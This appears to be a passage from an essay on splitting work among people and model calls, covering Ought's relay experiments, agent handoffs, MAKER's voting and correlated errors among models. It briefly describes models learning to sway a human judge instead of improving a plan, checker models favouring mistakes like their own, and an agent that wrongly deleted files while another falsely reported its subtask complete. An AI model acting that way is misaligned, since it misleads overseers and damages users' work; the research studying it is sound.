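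An experiment can confirm the answer to a subquestion without showing that it was the right subquestion to ask. Sea trials would confirm that the novice's ship covers 40 miles in four hours, but exposing his mistake would require a test of the whole plan, such as a simulated voyage out and back. Such a test is practical for a ship but not for every task. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transport system, a task beyond human scale in which each new piece of evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

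Experiments are also awkward for stateless copies. Ought notes that looking up a fact in an encyclopaedia causes no trouble, because it leaves the encyclopaedia unchanged. Talking to a user or operating a computer changes the situation for whoever acts next, so copies working separately could interfere with each other. One of Ought's solutions is a token that only one worker can hold and must use up to act. Ships deal with the same problem by letting only the conning officer order the ship's movements.

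### What present systems learn from

The argument for trusting HCH assumes that each call does what Hugh would do. Current language models are further from this than their name may suggest, because developers train them in other ways after they learn to predict text that people wrote.

The small model in *Recursive Language Models* learned to run a call tree by copying the recorded work of a much larger model rather than a person's. The researchers reasoned that any general model can handle the calls at the bottom, which are ordinary requests, and that the hard part is learning to act as the top call, which must decide when a further call would be useful. The top call works in a programming environment that holds the whole of a long document, giving the tree a good external memory. The model writes code to search the document or send parts of it to other calls. The researchers also trained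 a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a higher score.

Christiano foresaw this and defined a separate reinforcement version of HCH. In the imitating version, each call predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the others, while in the reinforcement version it gives whatever answer Hugh would rate most highly after consulting them. He guessed that the reinforcement version could probably make full use of the underlying system's abilities and that the imitating version probably could not. Developers who want the most capable system therefore have a reason to move away from imitation.

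With that move they lose the claim that a sensible person would have taken every step, since a call only has to produce something Hugh approves of. If his approval is the reward, training directly favours persuasive answers, even before any parent in a tree chooses between replies. If the reward comes from a check that doesn't depend on persuasion, such as running a program to see whether it works, training favours answers that pass the check. In programming or mathematics, such a check is a better basis for trust than Hugh's opinion. Nobody has such a check for choosing between two transport systems, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgement, and the model may learn to influence that judgement instead of improving the plan.

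## Programmers solving problems in ten-minute relays

Between September and November 2018, Ought used 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, to see how well people would do if nobody could work on a problem for more than ten minutes. Anyone can enter an answer on the site and learn at once whether it is right, which isn't possible with a question like which transport system a city should choose.

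The first player received a puzzle, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in an online editor. After ten minutes that player left, and someone who had seen none of the work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player got the right answer.

One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. For 100 there are more than 190 million, so a player has to find and program a rule that calculates the count for a large number from the counts for smaller ones. A player who finds the rule in the ninth minute has one minute left to explain it to the next player, who is a stranger.

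Each new player began with no memory of the problem, as a stateless call does. A player who doubted a line of code also usually couldn't ask whoever wrote it and had only the notes to go by, whereas a navy plotter who doubts a bearing can ask the bearing taker about it.

### Four answers from 48 hours of work

Over 48 hours, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. Chains of more than five people worked on 25 of the puzzles.

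Those 48 hours amount to 288 turns, or about 72 minutes per puzzle. Ought expected one of its players working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes, and the relay to take substantially longer. Many chains therefore stopped too early to reasonably expect an answer.

Some of the failures were near misses. Thirteen attempts at a puzzle called A Scoop of Blancmange led to an answer that was wrong by one hundred-millionth, and seven people made real progress on Empty Chairs. The relay sometimes worked as intended, as on Prize Strings, where the players built quickly on each other's work and had the correct answer after three attempts.

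The experiment can't show how much the handovers hurt performance. Ought had earlier planned to test how much harder a problem becomes when isolated workers divide it up, but the relay had no comparison group of programmers solving the same puzzles alone. Skill also varied widely, and Ought acknowledged that some players could not have solved these puzzles even without the handovers.

### One wrong line, 41 players

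The longest chain worked on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. The puzzle was to count the numbers of up to 40 digits that are both pandigital and step numbers. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656.

The players' program kept a mark for each of the ten digits to record which ones a number contained. One line set the mark for the first digit to "false", as if that digit had not appeared. The program would then treat a number as incomplete and leave it out if its first digit did not appear again. The line was still there when the 41st player finished, after almost seven hours of combined work, and it probably helped to prevent a solution.

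Testing the program on ten-digit numbers alone would have exposed the error, because only one of them qualifies, 9876543210, and a program with this fault would count none. But a player could only think of that test after understanding the puzzle, working out what the marks were for, and deciding to distrust code that strangers had already built on. Project Euler rejects a wrong answer without showing whether the fault is in one line or the entire method.

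To use an invented figure, suppose each player needed eight minutes to read the puzzle, the notes and the code, leaving two minutes for checking. The 41 players would have 82 minutes in total to find the bug, but never more than two minutes at a stretch. One programmer working alone for the same 410 minutes would need to do the eight minutes of reading only once.

Forty-one programmers could see the faulty line. They had most of what Seifert and Hutchins found necessary for catching an error, but not enough time to pay attention to anything beyond the next step.

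### What a stranger needs from the notes

One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes, leaving the player no time even to rephrase the problem for the next player.

The same player made the most progress when the notes asked for a self-contained task. One puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what the puzzle is about. Finding a bug is harder to hand over because it often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code. Anthropic makes a similar point about a program that models the early universe. A small numerical error in it can shift everything that follows, so Anthropic suggests that work on it may suit one agent working in sequence better than many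 working in parallel.

The players invented some remedies themselves, such as labelling their notes with square brackets and striking through passages to show the next player what to read and what to skip. When the notes for a puzzle about prime numbers became messy, some players spent their turns tidying them and writing out next steps. Ought also found it helpful when players restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for finished parts, and kept a task list that separated jobs ready to start from those still too vague.

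A player who spends a turn tidying the code makes no progress on the problem in that turn. Ought concluded that a group does well only if its members stop trying to make as much progress as they can by themselves, and that people tended to need several attempts to learn this.

One reader of the results suggested telling one player in every few to only organise the notes. The players on at least one puzzle had apparently written a similar rule into their document. A designer could give the same instruction to one model call in every few. Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to organise Claude's memory and correct mistakes.

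### How much the failure proves

A participant gave Wentworth a bleaker account, saying that the shared document was mostly useless, people kept repeating each other's work, and little progress accumulated. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth doubts that people can split most hard problems at all, and says the players failed exactly as anyone who has watched real companies would expect.

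He also says this account basically matches Ought's own, but Prize Strings and Empty Chairs don't fit it. His version is second-hand, and he remembered the turns as about five minutes long. If he is right about the able player, the relay may have contributed little even to some of the four successes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful than Wentworth about systems like HCH, had also expected the relay to struggle. Before anyone played, he estimated that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as much work in a relay as it would alone, or over 1,500 turns. That is more than five times as many turns as the volunteers played on all 40 puzzles combined. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, although he could imagine the fifth player solving it and ignoring the first four.

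Shah suspects that the players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a procedure in advance. Defenders of HCH can add that it requires an enormous tree of workers with practised strategies, whereas Ought tested short chains of beginners. This is a fair reason not to treat the relay as a refutation. But if supporters expected a trial on this scale to fail, they must base their confidence on something other than trials with people.

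Ought did try dividing work into trees, though not enormous ones. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants, who mostly answered reading questions from a US college entrance test. Participants generally had up to 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought judged that dividing the work was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and thought the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice.

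Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) is less encouraging. It reports that dividing up tasks of any interesting complexity required extremely large trees of subtasks. By then Ought had switched to dividing up the judging of answers. A judge who could read at most 650 characters questioned two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, who had both read a whole music review. Each question produced a new pair of answers, and another judge decided between them in the same way. One such tree ran for over two months and involved 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people without reaching a verdict.

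Ought had hoped that players would develop good strategies by trying to win. They mostly didn't, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies with more focus than occasional players could. This weakens the argument that the relay's players only needed practice, but it leaves open whether a tree would work if somebody first devised a good procedure and then taught it to everyone.

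### The same relay with coding agents

Programmers now routinely run language models in relays, because long jobs don't fit into one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to forgetful engineers working in shifts. A larger window only postpones the handover. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) fills up, and that models get worse well before it is full.

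An experiment by KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, comes close to repeating Ought's with models. They interrupted a model called Qwen while it was fixing faults in real software, then had a new run take over the same files. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the full log of the earlier work, a summary, or notes under fixed headings. These are the results when Qwen took over from Qwen:

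| What the successor received | Median actions and tool results | Faults fixed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

Both kinds of notes cut the successor's work by nearly half, but they improved its success rate so little that the difference could be chance. The success rates are also inflated, because the first run had already fixed the fault in a third of the 181 takeovers. In the 110 cases with work left to do, the success rate was 14 to 24 per cent, depending on the model, when successors had only the files, and 24 to 28 per cent with the best form of handover.

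Reading a long handover takes up much more of a person's turn than of a model's. A typical opening input containing the full log was 87,000 characters long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about an hour, or six of Ought's ten-minute turns, to read that much text. The model could use all of it from the start, and it needed fewer steps with the full log than with a summary.

A model can still read something and fail to act on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models kept to earlier decisions and avoided repeating finished steps in 739 invented tasks that another model had begun. All six had their highest average scores when they received the full history, but even the most successful model met every requirement in only 58 per cent of tasks. When the models received only a short text, five of the six had higher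 average scores with organised notes than with an equally long piece of the latest transcript. This result supports the relay players who spent their turns tidying.

Notes can also do harm. KC and Budathoki warn that a successor may trust its predecessor's interpretation too much. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Handoff Tax* that the value of a history depends on who wrote it. When a strong model took over from a weaker one, it did better with the files alone than with the files and the weaker model's history. Its success rate was 72 per cent without the history and 69 per cent with it in a pair of Claude models, and 80 per cent without and 68 per cent with it in a pair of GPT models. When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, it did worse without the history. Wentworth's story of an able player who ignored the notes fits this pattern.

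In the Claude pair, the strong model did even better when it discarded the weaker model's files too and started again, and this cost less than continuing with the full history. A fresh start might also have helped the 41-person chain, since it would have removed the faulty line.

Ought's players had some advantages over stateless calls because they remembered earlier puzzles, could get better at handing over work, and could discuss strategy in a chat. One player says the experience still affects how they document their own projects. Training can give a model a similar skill at handing over work. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes how to train a model to reason in short chunks. After each chunk, the program clears the model's input and keeps only a brief passage from the end of the chunk. The model's progress then depends on that passage, so it learns to include the information needed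 for the next chunk.

Designers can build other aids into the handover. InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer who says Anthropic's system for long coding jobs has written feature lists, enforced tests, step-by-step progress records, and a script that starts every session from a working program. Enforced tests would probably have helped the 41-person chain most. If an early player had written the test with 9876543210 and the program had run it after every turn, each later player would have seen it fail and wouldn't have needed time to think of the test.

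## A million steps without an error by calls that see one step each

Ought's players spent much of each ten-minute turn working out where the last player had stopped. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a new player can learn this from three short lists, one for the discs on each of the three pegs. The discs are all different sizes and start in a stack on one peg. A player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 and 20 discs take 1,048,575.

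*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disc puzzle without a wrong move. Every move came from fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no lengthy reasoning before it answers. In earlier tests, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go mostly succeeded with up to five or six discs and almost always failed with more.

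The calls in MAKER had no memory of earlier moves, no personal stake in the result, and no human-like role such as captain or evaluator. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately avoided human job titles and defined each call's role by its one step. MAKER is therefore the strongest evidence that a system can be extremely reliable without any of these features, at least on a puzzle like this one.

### One move per call

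Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The call returned its move and the resulting position, and a program put both into the next call's input.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) helps explain why long single runs fail. It reports that when models had to list many Towers of Hanoi moves in one reply, their accuracy fell as it would if small random errors had accumulated, not as it would if their reasoning had collapsed.

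Splitting up the work makes such errors easy to outvote, though it doesn't remove them. Suppose a model gets 999 moves in 1,000 right. It would write 10,000 correct moves in one reply only about once in 22,000 attempts, so comparing a handful of attempts would be of little use. If it writes one move per reply, nearly all the replies for the same move match.

### Voting until one answer is three ahead

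For each step, MAKER collected replies from separate calls until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the first three replies matched, that answer won. If they split two to one, the leading answer won if it also got the next two votes; otherwise, voting continued.

The chance that the right answer wins follows from the gambler's ruin result. Here p is the chance that one reply is right, and k is the lead an answer needs to win. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree.

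Suppose the right answer wins a race in which w votes go against it. It must have w + k votes, and any particular order of those votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Reversing every vote gives a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first race is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio doesn't depend on w, so it holds for all the races together, and the chance that the right answer wins is

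1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, (1 − p)/p is about one in 1,000, and its cube is about one in a billion. The vote therefore picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. Over 1,048,575 steps, the chance of no error at all is about 99.9 per cent. A smaller lead would not have been enough:

| Lead required | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of no error in the 20-disc puzzle | Chance of no error in a billion steps |
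|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

At p = 0.999, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer. A task 1,000 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, so the number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of three takes just over three replies per step on average, or about 3.15 million for the whole puzzle. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong would probably finish the puzzle without error if the program required a lead of eight, which would take about ten replies per step.

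In Christiano's reliability amplification, the copies have to judge each other's proposals. MAKER's program only has to see whether two replies are identical.

### When more votes make things worse

The formula also shows that voting fails when p is one half or less. At exactly one half, the right answer wins half the time, whatever the lead. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time with a lead of three and less than 2 per cent with a lead of ten. Requiring a larger lead then makes the system more likely to choose the wrong answer, and in MAKER the next call would start from that answer as if it were correct.

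The threshold of one half applies when all the wrong replies agree. If they differ, the right answer can win with a smaller share. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, with enough votes, the right answer wins if it is more likely than any single wrong answer. With only two possible answers, its probability must again be more than one half.

This kind of voting also requires correct replies to match. A programming problem can have many correct solutions, so counting identical texts may produce no winner even when several replies are correct. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples raised the score on one set of programming problems by only two percentage points.

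### Discarding suspect replies

MAKER discarded a reply and asked again if it ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that both tended to happen when the reasoning in a reply was muddled. To study this, they allowed the first two replies for each step up to 2,048 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. One long reply missed that disc 2 was underneath disc 1. It found three legal moves where, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

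Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them mattered more on the steps where several calls went wrong together. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. When Meyerson and colleagues kept the long replies and repaired the badly formatted ones, they found many more steps where both votes were wrong. Discarding both kinds of reply eliminated some of these double errors.

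The program's format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the discs from 1 to 20 exactly once. It discarded the vote of any call that dropped a disc while copying the position, even if every other call dropped the same disc. Like the third bearing in a navy position fix, this check relies on a fact about the task instead of on agreement. It can't catch a wrong position in which each disc appears exactly once.

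### Step 10,241

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether calls tended to fail on the same steps. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times.

This is good evidence that repeated errors were not common, but the puzzle has 100 times as many steps as the sample. If one step in 10,000 reliably misled the model, a sample of this size would include no such steps more than a third of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 100.

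One step in the full run, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. Disc 13 was alone on the second peg, and the third peg held a pile with disc 14 at the bottom and disc 2 on top. The right move was to put disc 2 on disc 13. Some calls read the list for the third peg from the wrong end, took disc 14 to be on top, and moved disc 13 onto it.

These calls all made the same wrong move, but some wrote disc 13 at the start of the third peg's list and others wrote it at the end. The program compared positions as well as moves, so it counted their replies as two different answers.

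The 18 votes were split among three answers and the right answer won by three, so it had at most ten votes and the wrong move had at least eight. If the program had compared only the moves, the right one would not yet have won after 18 votes and might already have lost. Meyerson and colleagues then drew more samples and found that the right answer's lead kept growing. They still treat the step as a reason to look for better ways to make errors independent, such as rewording the question for each call. Shared errors can be much harder to overcome on harder tasks.

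### What the designers supplied

The calls had very little to work out because people supplied a strategy that determines every move once a call has read the position correctly. People also divided the task into steps and chose a way of writing the position that leaves nothing out. Because they knew the right answer to every step, they could measure the model's error rate in advance and calculate how large a lead to require.

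A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to find out for how long model calls can keep carrying out clear instructions, which they distinguish from the insight needed to devise those instructions.

MAKER needed no persistent memory, largely because the position and the previous move contain everything about the past that affects the next move. Anchan and Sen (2026) calculate in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that a million-step task has a fair chance of success only if the voting error per step and the chance of losing essential information at each handover are both around one in a million or smaller. A list of all 20 discs loses nothing. If a summary left out something essential once in every 1,000 handovers, the chain would almost certainly fail, however good the voting was.

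Dividing a task also moves work from the model to the people who build the system around it, as *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) points out. Their fixed rules can then fail when the inputs vary. In the paper's example, a table of bone names for animated characters stops working when a character's designer has named the bones differently.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting calls split up a problem themselves. In a small trial on multiplication, some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this with each half. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This goes further than splitting the problem by hand, although the model's training data probably included well-known ways to split up multiplication.

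### Why a harbour is different

A navigation team bringing a ship into harbour starts without a complete description of its situation. Sailors have to measure the ship's position, and the measurements can be wrong, so the position they mark on the chart may not be where the ship is. In the puzzle, by contrast, a reply determines where the discs are once the program accepts it.

Tasks that are mostly text often have the same problem. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that whoever builds the system has to supply three things that the standard mathematics of sequential decisions requires and no language environment provides: a set of possible states, a rule for turning observations into a state, and a test for when the task is finished. A call that votes on the next step can choose the right step for the state it assumes but be wrong about that state, and then every other call with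 the same input is likely to be wrong too.

The right subtasks may also be unknown. If the calls had voted on the novice's question about how far a ship goes in four hours, they would have agreed on 40 miles, which is correct but useless. That mistake could not happen in MAKER because its designers had, in effect, chosen all the questions in advance. When the *Palau*'s gyrocompass failed, nobody on the ship knew a suitable way to divide the work, and the sailors had to find one while they kept navigating.

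Errors are easier to recover from in a harbour than in the puzzle, though. The team sights its landmarks again every three minutes, so a bad fix need not spoil the next one. MAKER's calls received only what the previous step had produced, so if the program had accepted a wrong position, later calls would have had no independent observation to check it against.

### Harder puzzles, ledgers and phones

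Research from 2026 suggests that dividing a task often helps with less tidy work too, but not with the almost perfect reliability that MAKER achieved.

The closest test used a different puzzle and other models, and it left out MAKER's step of discarding suspect replies. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them and must swap places. With n pieces on each side, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave the model the best strategy, used a fresh call for each move, and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), but in only 16 per cent with 12 (168 moves).

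The model almost never failed on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so voting reliably chose the wrong answer. In those cases it usually picked the right move but then miscopied the board, typically leaving out one piece from a long row of identical red ones. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear how much discarding suspect replies would help. It might help a great deal with this mistake, because a program could count the pieces, as MAKER's program counted the discs.

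Their own remedy is to have each call cover more than one step. When one-move replies disagree, the system asks for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then uses the rest to vote on the current step. A call that has to continue from its own move may detect an error in it, and a call that starts one move earlier may avoid the error altogether.

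With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts with 13 pieces on each side, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80 per cent with 17 on each side, a puzzle that takes 323 moves. To achieve this improvement with 13 pieces, o4-mini used nearly five times as many tokens as it did with plain voting. The result is also a reason not to make steps as small as possible, since the context that Meyerson and colleagues removed to keep calls focused turned out to be useful for correcting errors.

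Anchan and Sen tested a task in which workers could not simply pass on a short and complete position. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the running balance of invented ledgers, in which some entries referred to earlier ones only by number. One system worked through the whole ledger in a single conversation. The other started afresh every five entries, with a note from its predecessor that gave the balance, the amounts on hold and recent transactions. These are the shares of 100 ledgers that ended with exactly the right balance:

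| Entries in the ledger | One conversation | Fresh start every five entries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Starting afresh helped at every length, but accounts that are right one time in ten are too unreliable to trust. This system did not use voting, which might have reduced the errors within steps that caused most of its failures. But if the researchers' estimate of a loss of about 3.5 per cent per handover is right, 19 handovers alone would still bring success down to about half. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true loss could be zero.

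Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied how finely a system divided the work of deciding how sales tax applies to 40 invented cross-border transactions. Each decision involved five subtasks. One worker doing all five was right 72 per cent of the time, five separate workers 77 per cent, and two intermediate arrangements 83 per cent each. The intermediate arrangements' advantage over five workers was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. Santos also inserted a single false record in the correct format. This made every arrangement less accurate and did the most damage to the finely divided ones, which shows that a format check gives a system little protection from plausible false information.

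On a computer, one worker's mistake can change what the next worker starts with. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a test of long and repetitive computer tasks, found that dividing the work was counterproductive on its own. In one run, a worker wrongly decided that some uploaded receipts were incorrect and deleted them. It then looked for the files in the wrong folder and gave up when it could not find them. The next worker started from that state, misread its own instructions as a request to upload a receipt, and reported its subtask as complete.

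Agents that operate Android phones had better results in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026). On one set of 90 tasks, success fell by 26 percentage points when the researchers stopped dividing the work among a planner, a decision-maker and an executor. On short tasks that involved only one screen, the division made no significant difference. The system also used ordinary code to check whether an action had worked, for example by reading the text in a box after the agent had typed in it. MAKER never needed this sort of feedback. Removing the text check alone had no significant effect on the phone agents' success.

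## Teams of model copies that make the same mistakes

Voting worked on the 20-disc puzzle because separate calls seldom got the same step wrong. Copies of one model fail together much more often when they have to work out what a teammate means. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often this happens in a version of the card game Hanabi.

### Three observers of one player

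In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. They score as a team by playing cards in the right order, and they rely on each other's hints. In this version, each player has one of two secret conventions for reading hints. Under one, a hint about colour means "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about number means "keep these". The other reverses these meanings. A player giving a hint must use the receiver's convention, or the receiver may play a card that the team needed to keep.

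With four players, three observers have to work out each player's convention. Beaumaster and Schrater gave language models the transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and asked for every player's convention. They used separate answers from one model to stand for separate observers. These are the results for players who had received a hint, which is the only evidence of a player's convention:

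| Observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |
| Three different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with Opus 5.5 cut a single observer's error rate by about two-thirds, but cut the chance that all three observers were wrong by less than half. If the observers' errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen by a factor of more than 20. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini gave about as much protection as 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 gave about as much as 1.11.

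A model can become much more accurate without its copies getting better at covering for each other's mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that out of 100 players, a weak model always misreads 10 and misreads another 44 half the time. Its error rate is 32 per cent. Three copies all misread the first 10 players and, on average, an eighth of the other 44, so all three fail about 16 per cent of the time. A stronger model always misreads 8 players and misreads another 6 half the time, so its error rate is 11 per cent and its three copies all fail about 9 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement is on players the weak model misread only some of the time, where its copies would often have disagreed anyway.

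The real models behaved much like this. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player who had received a hint, three other copies all did the same 41 per cent of the time. For Opus the figure was 78 per cent. The invented figures imply 40 and 76 per cent. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but it was no more accurate about these players and its copies failed together just as often.

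Before running their tests, Beaumaster and Schrater preregistered 73 predictions. Of these, 48 came true, three came partly true, 21 failed, and one went unscored. One that came true was that copies of a Claude model would fail together far more often than independent observers. They analysed GPT-5.4-mini without a prior prediction, so the comparison between Haiku and Opus, which shows the same pattern, is safer evidence. All these results come from one game and essentially one prompt.

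People also fail together, because some cases are hard for everybody. Beaumaster and Schrater studied people labelling small photographs, judging emotions in video clips and forecasting world events. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent for the photographs, and 2.7 times as often for the clips and forecasts. But as people became more accurate, the rate at which all three failed fell roughly in line with the individual error rate, whereas for the models it fell more slowly.

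Hard cases explain most of the models' joint failures too. The remaining joint failures are specific to the model and are more frequent in more accurate models. Copies of Opus failed together 1.66 times as often as case difficulty and the model's accuracy could explain, while copies of Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess.

### When shared errors do less damage

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of faults get through. If their errors are fully shared, 20 per cent get through, because the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

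Suppose instead that two workers each supply half of a plan, and a mistake in either half ruins it. If each is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, 36 per cent of plans fail (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If the errors are fully shared, only 20 per cent fail, because both workers make their mistakes on the same plans. Sharing errors reduces failures here, although workers are right 80 per cent of the time in both examples.

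A call tree usually contains both arrangements. In the tree of 121 calls where any error spoils the answer, if each call has a 2 per cent error rate and errors are independent, the answer is right about 9 per cent of the time. If all the calls erred on the same occasions, it would be right 98 per cent of the time, but that is unrealistic because the calls in such a tree answer different questions. Errors are much more likely to coincide when several calls answer the same question, and designers usually repeat a question in the hope that some calls will catch the others' mistakes.

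Hanabi mostly resembles the pair of checkers, since one observer who reads a player correctly can often save that player's important cards. Beaumaster and Schrater planted errors in simulated teams and varied only whether all the observers shared them. A Hanabi team scores nothing once it has lost all its lives. With two or more lives, sharing the errors reduced a team's score by between 17 and 35 per cent of what it could have gained from knowing everyone's convention. With only one life, a single misreading can end the game, so they predicted that sharing errors would help. It made almost no difference, because the harm and the benefit of sharing cancelled out.

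### Different companies, same wrong answers

Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

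Random choice is a weak baseline, because a tempting wrong answer would attract independent people too. More worryingly, the most accurate models shared the most errors, even after accounting for models that came from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. That analysis compared only models from different developers and subtracted the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone.

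Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51 per cent against 41. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say they can't establish cause without a way to make a model less similar while keeping its abilities. If the similarity does cause the higher scores, a checking call will be most likely to accept the mistakes it would have made itself.

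*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

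The vote was not useless. It beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average score was only about 75 per cent. But if 15 models of that average accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, so shared errors probably cost the vote most of its potential benefit. (Manrique and colleagues make more of the fact that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Fifteen people guessing at random among four options would manage that as well.)

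### How much a mixed team gains

In the Hanabi test, all three members of a team misread a player 7.5 per cent of the time when the team combined three different Claude models, against 9 per cent when it consisted of copies of Opus. Diversity helped even though the average member of a mixed team was much less accurate than Opus. The mixed teams still failed 15 times as often as three independent observers of the same accuracy would.

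Averaging estimates from copies of the same model barely reduced error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). Unlike voting, averaging can let guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low, but this happened very little. Fifteen models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions that call for rough estimates, with errors measured in powers of ten. Teams of 30 copies had a median error only 1.7 per cent lower than that of a single copy. If each model's estimates had scattered evenly around the right answer, averaging 30 of them would have cut the error by 74 to 79 per cent.

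The estimates did scatter, but around the wrong number. For the median model, a proportion *ρ* = 0.906 of the variation in error was common to every answer that the model gave to a question. A team of *N* copies is then worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, which for 30 copies comes to 30 / 27.3, or 1.1. All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, although this habit explained only about a sixth of the common error.

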